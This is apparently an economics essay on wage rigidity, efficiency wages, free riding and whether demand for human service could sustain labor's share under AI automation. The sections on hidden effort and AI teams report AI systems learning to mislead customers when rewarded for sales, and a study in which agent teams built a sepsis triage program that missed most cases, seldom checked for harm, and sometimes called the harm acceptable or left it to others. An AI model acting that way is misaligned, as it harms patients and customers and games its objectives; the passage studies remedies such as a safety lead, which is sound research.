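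As Schaefer and Singleton (2022) recount, Keynes argued in 1936 that workers' refusal to accept nominal pay cuts kept labor too expensive in recessions and so raised unemployment. James Tobin added in 1972 that moderate inflation helps, because it lowers real pay without a nominal cut. If furniture prices rise 2 percent a year and the workshop freezes pay, it can afford the ninth worker again after about six months and the tenth after a little over five years. Keynes doubted that wage cuts across a whole economy would end a slump, since workers who earn less spend less.

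Economists disagree about how many layoffs rigid pay causes. In Microeconomic Insights' *Pay cuts versus layoffs*, Steven Davis and Pawel Krolikowski describe a 2018 survey of people in Illinois who had just started claiming unemployment benefits. Of those who had lost their jobs permanently, 60 percent would have accepted a 5 percent pay cut to stay another year, and a third would have accepted a cut of 25 percent. Fewer than 3 percent of all those surveyed had discussed cuts in pay, benefits or hours with their employer. Davis and Krolikowski estimate that pay cuts could have prevented about a quarter of the permanent layoffs, though the estimate relies on workers' guesses about what their employers would have done.

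Employers are more skeptical that pay cuts would save jobs. In *Why Firms Lay Off Workers Instead of Cutting Wages*, Bertheau, Kudlyak and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,013 Danish firms about the pandemic year of 2020. Of the firms that had laid people off, 73 percent agreed that lower pay would not have saved the jobs, according to their summary. A pay cut risks driving away the people a firm most wants to keep, while layoffs let it choose who leaves. For 24 percent of firms, all the layoffs would have happened within two years even without the crisis.

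American employers cut pay in 2020. In *Nominal Wage Adjustments during the Pandemic Recession*, Grigsby, Hurst and colleagues (2021) counted as many cuts in three months as in the whole Great Recession. But firms that cut pay also tended to shed many workers, so the cuts don't seem to have replaced layoffs. Rigid pay probably causes some, but not most, of the unemployment in a recession.

### Paying people to make an effort

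Some employers may also pay more than they need to fill a job, because higher pay gets more effort out of people. Economists call this an efficiency wage. In Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz's 1984 version, people work harder because the extra pay gives them more to lose if they are fired.

Suppose slacking spares a worker $20 worth of effort a day, and the employer notices it one day in fifty. The worker then has a reason to work hard only if dismissal would cost at least $1,000. It would cost nothing if an equally good job were available the next morning. One firm can make dismissal costly by paying more than its rivals. If every firm raises its wages, none pays more than the others, but the higher wages reduce the number of jobs, so a dismissed worker has to spend time looking for one. If each day without work costs $100, ten days of looking add up to the required $1,000.

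This adds to the unemployment that rigid wages cause. An unemployed person can't get a job by offering to work for less, because the employer would expect anyone on that wage to slack.

Bewley's interviews support only part of this argument. Managers told him that threats of dismissal hurt morale, and that companies used them mostly in low-paid, short-term jobs that were easy to monitor. For work that was hard to monitor, companies relied on workers' goodwill. A fair wage paid to keep that goodwill is also a kind of efficiency wage. But the experiment by Kube and colleagues suggests that pay affects goodwill mainly when pay falls. This is a better explanation of why employers don't cut wages than of why they would set them high to begin with.

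### Hidden effort and free riding

Employers can often see results but not effort. Suppose a salesperson has one chance a month to win an order worth $2,000 to the firm, and hard work raises the chance of winning it from 50 to 80 percent. The salesperson would take an easy job for $500 a month but wants $800 for a hard one.

On flat pay, the salesperson has no reason to work hard. A bonus of at least $1,000 per sale provides one, because 30 percent of $1,000 covers the $300 cost of the extra effort. But the salesperson then earns no bonus one month in five through bad luck, and might want another $100 a month to accept that risk. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which misleading customers wins orders as often as hard work does, takes no effort, and later costs the firm $1,500 per order.

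| Pay | What the salesperson does | Expected pay | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, effort visible | Works hard | $800 | $800 |
| Flat, effort hidden | Takes it easy | $500 | $500 |
| $100 plus $1,000 per sale | Works hard | $900 | $700 |
| $100 plus $1,000 per sale, customers easily misled | Misleads customers | $900 | −$500 |

Working in teams makes the problem worse. Suppose ten people share what they produce equally, and each can add $600 through extra effort that costs them $300. If all ten make the effort, each is $300 better off. But each person gets back only $60 of the $600 they add, so each does better by leaving the work to the others. Economists call this free riding. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that this is partly why firms have bosses, since an owner who keeps what remains after paying the team has a reason to check that everyone works.

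People also hold back when they have no money at stake. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, 85 percent of participants helped when they thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure, but only 31 percent did when they thought four others could hear it too (figures from tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect*, 2026). Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. If five bystanders each had an independent 31 percent chance of helping, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least one helped, so the victim would be no more likely to get help from five bystanders than from one.

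### Replacing workers who can resent a pay cut

Wage rigidity depends on workers' resentment of pay cuts, not on limits to copying workers. Employers would still hesitate to cut the pay of Hanson's copied minds if those minds resented cuts as much as the people they were copied from. Ordinary workers' pay could move freely if they regarded wages as market prices, and Bewley notes that salespeople already accept large swings in income.

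Compute has no morale, so a chip does the same work at a lower rent, and in a slump the rent can fall until someone wants to use the chip. Some AI prices may still be rigid for other reasons. In his later interviews about pricing, Bewley found that the prices of interchangeable goods change constantly, while companies with distinctive products keep their prices steady because they want to compete on quality. A company with a well-known AI assistant might therefore hold its subscription price through a recession.

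People would still resent pay cuts, and flexible AI prices could make them more likely to lose their jobs as a result. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $20 an hour and an AI service charges $22 for the same work. In a recession, the price of renting compute falls and the service drops its price to $18. The bookkeeper might have accepted $18, but the employer expects a pay cut to cause resentment and switches to the AI without offering one. Even if the AI's price returns to $22 after the recession, the employer has already reorganized the office and may not rehire the bookkeeper.

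The speed of automation matters for the same reason. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modeled, pay in cognitive occupations in 2030 is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI. If pay would otherwise have grown 3 percent a year, employers could spread that loss over six years and still give small annual raises. If the loss all came in the last three years, they would have to cut nominal pay by a total of about 3 percent over those years, and some would lay people off instead.

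### Hidden effort without a wage

An AI system doesn't need extra pay to make an effort, and its owner can record everything it does. But developers often train AI by rewarding measurable results, which can lead to the same outcome as the last row of the sales table. A system trained to maximize sales could learn to mislead customers if that raised its score.

Training can itself create the harmful tendency in an AI system, whereas the salesperson wanted money before taking the job and the bonus gave them a harmful way to get it. A salesperson who moves to flat pay no longer gains by misleading anyone, but an AI system might keep misleading people after training ends. Every copy of the system would have the same fault, although the developer could correct them all at once.

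### Responsibility in AI teams

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned Than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. The agents had to choose between these goals because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

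In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents that could not message one another. All nine used the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. They also had agents build a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points worse the teams did on safety than single agents.

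| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so testing a single agent is a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

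A team that catches fewer sepsis cases also spends less, so the result could mean either that teams cared more about the budget or that they didn't check for harm. The transcripts suggest that they often didn't check. On average, an agent noticed that the program was harming patients in only 27 percent of the ordinary team runs. Teams were also less likely than single agents to test the finished program and, when they found harm, to try to fix it. Some agents argued that the harm was acceptable or that another agent should deal with it.

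Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. This drop is weaker evidence than the gap itself, because they randomly assigned agents to work alone or in teams but could only observe the behavior. For the news recommender, the same behavior explained 16 percent of the gap, which could be due to chance.

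The most useful single change for the sepsis program was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Teams with a safety lead caught 26 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams, and the improvement was 32 points when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. In a separate test, the older Opus 4.1 wrote more ethical consulting proposals when the team had an independent ethics lead.

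### How far the likeness to people goes

Human organizations also put one person in charge of safety, but the same remedy can work on problems with different causes. Free riding in the economic sense can't easily explain these results, because the agents had no pay to share and no leisure to protect. As copies of one model working toward the same goals, they also had no obvious conflict of interest.

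Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a simpler cause. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, since an agent that exceeds its assignment can do damage. A coder told to write one module may therefore leave alone a fault elsewhere that the same model would fix if it were responsible for the whole program. The design of the teams also matters. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) points out that developers take inspiration from people when they design AI systems, so the resemblance to people may be "more nurture than nature".

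If that is right, this kind of failure comes partly from dividing up the work and could continue among workers with no private interests. It may be easier to correct in AI teams, because a developer can change an agent's instructions in minutes or train the next model differently. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and even with their best remedy, Opus 4.6 teams scored 8 points below a single agent on the news task.

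## Could a preference for human service keep the labor share up?

Developers can copy an AI worker, speed it up and run it all night, but they can't make it human, which matters to some customers. A human-intrinsic good is one that people value partly because a person provides it, such as a live concert or a football match. If machines could do everything else, spending on these goods might keep labor's share of income well above zero, the level that most models of full automation predict.

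### A weak preference could be enough

Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, illustrates the case with a formula for a typical consumer's satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods the consumer gets, and L is the amount of human service. The preference for human service is weak. Human service can add at most 1 unit of satisfaction, compared with up to 10 for machine-made goods, and the first bit of human service is worth a tenth as much as the first bit of machine-made goods.

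Consumers get the most from their money when an extra dollar adds the same satisfaction whichever way they spend it. Prices are therefore proportional to what one more unit adds, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human service. Labor's share of spending is

L e^(−L) ÷ [L e^(−L) + 10K e^(−K)].

Suppose L stays at 1, because the number of people is limited, while machines multiply.

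| K | Value of one more machine-made good | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human service | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Doubling K from 5 to 10 cuts the value of one more machine-made good by a factor of about 150. Consumers have more of these goods but spend almost nothing on them, so nearly all the money goes to people. As K grows without limit, the labor share tends to 1. It also does so under any other formula that puts a ceiling on the satisfaction from machine-made goods.

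The labor share falls and then rises as K grows. It is 29 percent when K is 0.1 and reaches its lowest point, 9 percent, when K is 1. In an economy like this, a long decline in the labor share would not necessarily be permanent.

These are shares of consumer spending, and some income goes to investment instead. If a fifth of all income paid for new machines built by other machines, a labor share of 99 percent of consumer spending would be 79 percent of income.

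### What standard models leave out

Most growth models have a single product, output, which people either consume or turn into capital, so adding a machine always means giving up the same amount of consumption. If people are essential for making output in such a model, they are also essential for making machines. Labor can then keep a high share only if machines can't build more machines without human help. That seems unlikely under full automation, since few customers care whether a person built the robots that made their car.

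Trammell suggests modeling capital goods and consumer goods separately. Machines could then build other machines without human labor, while consumers still wanted some human service. Capital would grow quickly and human service would stay scarce, as in the table. Capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods in recent decades, so a fixed relative price is a poor assumption even now.

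Standard models also usually assume that preferences are homothetic, meaning that people divide their budgets the same way however rich they are. This assumption rules out luxuries, but human service is a luxury in Trammell's formula. Suppose there are five machine-made goods and one unit of human service per person, and nearly everyone has the same budget. At the resulting prices, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human service. Someone with half the average budget spends 20 percent of it on human service, someone with the average budget spends 52 percent, and someone with twice the average spends 68 percent. A model with fixed budget shares would leave out this tendency for growth to raise the labor share.

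### What richer households buy

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas expects AI to move spending and jobs into what he calls the relational sector, where the worker is part of what the customer is buying. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts. He argues that as AI makes standardized goods cheap, people can afford more of everything and will spend much of the gain on these services.

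Cost disease would push spending the same way, but Imas's argument relies mainly on rising incomes. He cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 percent of the historical movement between farming, manufacturing and services to income and about a quarter to relative prices. He claims only that labor's share of income will remain substantial, not that it will rise or even stay where it is.

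In the American spending survey for 2022, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. According to Imas, the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But machines could not do most of this work in 2022, so we can't tell from the survey whether households preferred human service or had no alternative. A family that pays for a private university, for example, may want the degree and care little about who gives the lectures.

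Imas also points to Starbucks, which reduced automation in its cafés and hired more baristas after deciding that hospitality brought customers back. The company restored comfortable seats and ceramic cups as part of the same effort, so any increase in repeat visits may not be due to the baristas alone.

His other evidence is about exclusivity. People often want a product more when others can't have it, and because this desire depends on comparison, more wealth doesn't satisfy it. In experiments by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, the price people would pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that some others, chosen at random, could not get it. With Graelin Mandel, Imas had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but only 21 percent to the value of AI-made art, perhaps because buyers felt that an AI could always make another.

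In the art experiment, human work had an advantage, but exclusivity still raised the value of an AI-made print by a fifth. People who want something exclusive can also buy things that need almost no labor, such as a beach.

### Luxuries and a falling labor share

Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, measured how much labor goes into what different households buy. For each of several hundred goods and services, he calculated how much of the price ends up as pay anywhere along the supply chain, then matched these figures to the spending of about 92,000 American households. The share of spending that ended up as pay was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th. Labor-intensive goods are therefore luxuries, so economic growth should by itself raise the labor share.

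The American labor share nevertheless fell by 5.3 points between 1982 and 2007 in Hubmer's data. He attributes this to cheaper equipment. The price of equipment and software relative to consumer goods fell by about 3 percent a year before 1982 and about 6 percent a year afterward. In his model, rising incomes offset the replacement of workers by machines until the early 1980s, when replacement became too fast for them to offset. The labor share fell most for goods whose production uses a lot of equipment, which fits this account.

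This explanation, like Karabarbounis and Neiman's, works only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1, but most estimates are below 1. Hubmer's estimate covers the whole supply chain, so it includes cases where a firm replaces its own workers by buying from a supplier that uses more machines.

The income effect is small. If a household at the 10th percentile began to spend like one at the 90th, labor's share of its spending would rise by 6 to 8 percentage points. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modeled, AI lowers the labor share by 15 percentage points in six years. Tastes like those in Hubmer's data could slow such a fall but not prevent it.

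Labor-intensive goods are also a much wider category than human-intrinsic ones. A household that hires an accountant is buying a lot of labor, but it might happily switch to software that did the job equally well.

### Other uses for the money

Trammell expects the labor share to approach zero in the long run, despite his own example. One reason is that the money consumers no longer spend on ordinary machine-made goods could go to scarce things other than human service, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, patented products, and inventions that no factory can yet mass-produce.

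Contests could also use a lot of capital. The outcome of a lawsuit, an advertising campaign or an arms race depends on how much each side spends relative to its rivals. If both sides in a lawsuit double their use of AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but a side that cut back alone would be at a disadvantage. Trammell argues that the price of goods used in contests might typically halve when their quantity doubles, so they would keep a constant share of spending. That would stop the labor share from approaching 1 without driving it to zero. If the biggest spender almost always wins, as might happen in war, spending on the contest could grow much further.

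Some people may also have goals that no amount of capital satisfies. Trammell's main example is a philanthropist who wants as many happy minds as possible and can use capital to create artificial ones. Another billion such minds would be worth as much to this person as the first billion. Many more people might value extra years of life in a similar way.

Status seeking could end up favoring capital too. Rich people may at first compete by hiring large staffs, but they can also compete by owning more companies than their neighbors. Those who prefer to invest will tend to accumulate more wealth than those who spend it on servants, so their tastes will have a growing influence on how wealth is used.

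### No time for a concert

Consumers have limited time, and Trammell argues that this could make human service worthless even if it were free. He changes the formula to

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

where L is now the fraction of time a consumer spends enjoying human service, and N measures the quality of what machines provide. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) is above 1, an hour with the machines is better than an hour at the concert, and the consumer stops going. Most people would similarly refuse a free ride on a slow horse if a car was waiting. Appetite and space at home impose the same kind of limit, because a human-cooked dinner or a handmade sofa takes the place of a machine-made one.

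In the formula, each hour of human service takes up an hour of the consumer's time, which is often wrong. A violinist's ten years of practice go into a two-hour concert, and a carpenter may spend a month on a table that takes up no more of the owner's time than any other table. Trammell acknowledges that people can consume a lot of labor at once in this way. Some human services also take up time that the customer could not put to better use, such as a night in a hospital bed.

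People might also satisfy a preference for human involvement with very little human work. For example, a machine could cook a meal and a person could add the salt. Trammell doubts that many customers would value this token contribution, but if they did, people would have little work unless customers paid a great deal for it.

### New products raise the ceiling

In the original example, the labor share rises because consumers run out of good uses for machines. Trammell thinks new products will keep preventing this. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would then spend nearly all their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no quantity of horses could replace.

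Soft drinks show the same thing on a smaller scale. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of the American soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Over that time, other companies kept introducing new drinks. If they had only made more of one rival drink, consumers would have grown tired of it and paid more for Coke.

Trammell represents new products as a rising ceiling on satisfaction. The table applies this to the earlier example, with the ceiling N starting at 10 and L still at 1. In the last column, the ceiling stays at 10, but consumers can also put capital to a use, such as philanthropy, that always adds 0.01 units of satisfaction per unit of capital.

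| K | Labor share, no new products | Labor share, ceiling rises as fast as K | Labor share, a use for capital that never loses its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% | 52% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 79% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.01% | 4% |

In the last column, most of the money goes to human service for a while, and then to philanthropy. So a use for capital that is almost worthless at the start can still determine the outcome.

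The middle column depends on how quickly new products appear. If the ceiling only doubled while K rose from 1 to 10, the labor share would be 35 percent instead of 1 percent. Ideas have been getting harder to find, so the ceiling might well rise more slowly than capital. Trammell replies that AI could do the inventing, and that the range of things intelligent machines could make is far larger than the range of things a human body can do.

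History supports him less than the Mongolian example suggests, because people designed and built most of the new products that replaced horses and yurts. Those products therefore supported the labor share even as they drew spending away from singers. Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, give roughly this explanation for why the labor share has stayed large, arguing that demand moves toward more sophisticated goods as machines take over old tasks. New products would reduce the labor share only if machines could make them from the start.

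### Performers, nurses and teachers

Performers' share of the economy is a test of whether people spend more on human-intrinsic goods as they get richer. The St. Louis Fed's *Value Added by Industry* (2026) shows that American arts, entertainment and recreation produced $331 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026, or about 1 percent of GDP. YCharts' *US GDP* (2026), which predates the latest data revision, gave 1.2 percent for the third quarter of 2025 and a long-term average of 1.03 percent. Trammell puts wages in the sector at less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Even that figure overstates performers' share, since the sector includes casinos and gyms.

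Imas considers performers a misleading example, and in the comments on his essay he told Trammell that care, education, therapy and hospitality matter far more. He writes in the essay that nearly 50 million people in the United States, or roughly three in ten employees, work in the more relational categories. Trammell accepted that if medicine and similar services are partly relational, the relational share of spending may have risen a lot.

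Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much of a nurse's or teacher's pay is for being human. Patients now get the skill and the person together, so their spending doesn't reveal how much they value each. Imas expects AI to take over the routine parts of these jobs and leave human contact as the main thing customers pay for. Suppose a nurse spends a quarter of each shift comforting and talking to patients, and machines take over the rest. The hospital would then need only a quarter as many nurses to provide the same amount of attention, and it would need all of them only if patients wanted four times as much. Many patients probably want more of a nurse's time, but not necessarily that much more.

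Relational jobs contain a lot of work that AI might do. Wong compared ratings of how relational occupations are, meaning how much they involve caring for, coordinating and influencing people, with three measures of exposure to AI. More relational occupations were more exposed on average (correlations between 0.40 and 0.54), largely because jobs such as nursing and teaching also involve a lot of thinking.

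Trammell and Imas also disagree about what rich people's spending shows. Medieval nobles spent heavily on servants and musicians, but Trammell argues that modern middle-class people, though far richer, spend less of their income on human performers because they have better things to buy. Imas replies that nobles had no automated alternatives, whereas today's billionaires can buy any machine-made product and still hire chefs and tailors. That distinction is fair for clothes and furniture, but it applies less well to care and cooking, because no machine can yet fully replace a nurse or a private chef.

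### Games with a human designer

An experiment can offer customers a machine-made product of similar quality and vary only what they know about who made it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did this in *Creative destruction* with more than 1,600 simple computer games and 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, while another AI designed games by itself and sent its ideas to the same agent. Consumers, who paid with real money, then stated how much they would pay, up to $1, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it was based on.

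In the first study, consumers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of human designers. The AI's games also did better than those of 180 people who worked in creative industries, although the AI had only one attempt at each game and couldn't test it. Amateur designers had predicted that the AI's games would fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals had predicted 17 cents less.

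To test for a preference for human work, Conlon and Schwardmann told some consumers, but not others, whether a human or an AI had designed each game. Across the studies, the AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than the human-designed games when consumers weren't told and 6.0 cents more when they were. Telling consumers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

The 0.8-cent gap between the two conditions is too small to distinguish from chance, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents either way. The experiment therefore rules out a large premium for these games, but it could have missed a real preference worth up to about 7 cents, nearly a fifth of the price of a human-designed game in the first study.

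The human designers also had a small role, because an AI wrote the code for every game. Consumers were therefore choosing between a person working with an AI and an AI working alone. They never met the designer, and they played for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about star musicians or authors. The results are even weaker evidence about therapy or childcare, where the customer may know the worker for years.

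Consumers who saw no labels couldn't tell whether a human or an AI had designed a game. On average, they estimated a 59 percent chance that a human had designed the AI's games and a 58 percent chance for the human-designed ones. When customers can't tell machine work from human work, a preference for human work can raise human pay only if they trust the label.

People express more enthusiasm for human work in surveys. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. But they had no money at stake, so some may have been expressing support for artists rather than predicting what they would pay.

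*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how much they would pay each month for AI agents in different areas of life. The median was $8.99 for help at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support, the lowest of any area. This fits Imas's view that people want human therapists, though respondents may instead doubt that the AI would help. They offered $5 for medicine and physical health, the same as for managing a household, and $3 for travel, where few people insist on a human agent.

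### Many workers or a few stars

A high labor share wouldn't necessarily support many workers. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and a total income of 100, of which labor receives 30. If all of them are nurses with equal pay, each earns 0.3. If one is a singer who earns 27, the other 99 earn an average of about 0.03. Trammell points out that if a few top entertainers kept the labor share up, everyone else's wages could still shrink toward zero as a share of GDP.

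Which outcome is more likely depends on whether the service can reach many customers at once. A recording or broadcast can bring one singer to a billion people, so most of the money can go to the few singers audiences like best. The economist Sherwin Rosen described this effect in 1981. A nurse can comfort only one nearby patient at a time, so the best nurses can't serve most of the market. Care and teaching would therefore spread income much more widely than entertainment, if customers still wanted people to do them.

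Past growth created demand for many ordinary workers. Comin and Mestieri calculate that changes in what people bought as their incomes rose explain 90 percent of the increase in low-skill occupations' share of American wages between 1980 and 2016, and 35 percent of the increase in high-skill occupations' share. But most consumers in those years had wages to spend.

Under full automation, demand for human service would depend on who owned the machines. Some readers of Imas's essay doubted that a small group of owners could employ everyone else. If 1 percent of people owned all the capital and the other 99 percent each worked 40 hours a week serving them, each owner would have to use 3,960 hours of service a week. An owner is awake for about 112 hours a week, so about 35 people would have to be working for each owner throughout that time. Workers could spend many of those hours out of the owner's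 sight, making goods by hand or rehearsing at length. If everyone owned an equal share of the capital, each person would have to use only 40 hours of other people's work a week to keep everyone employed full time.
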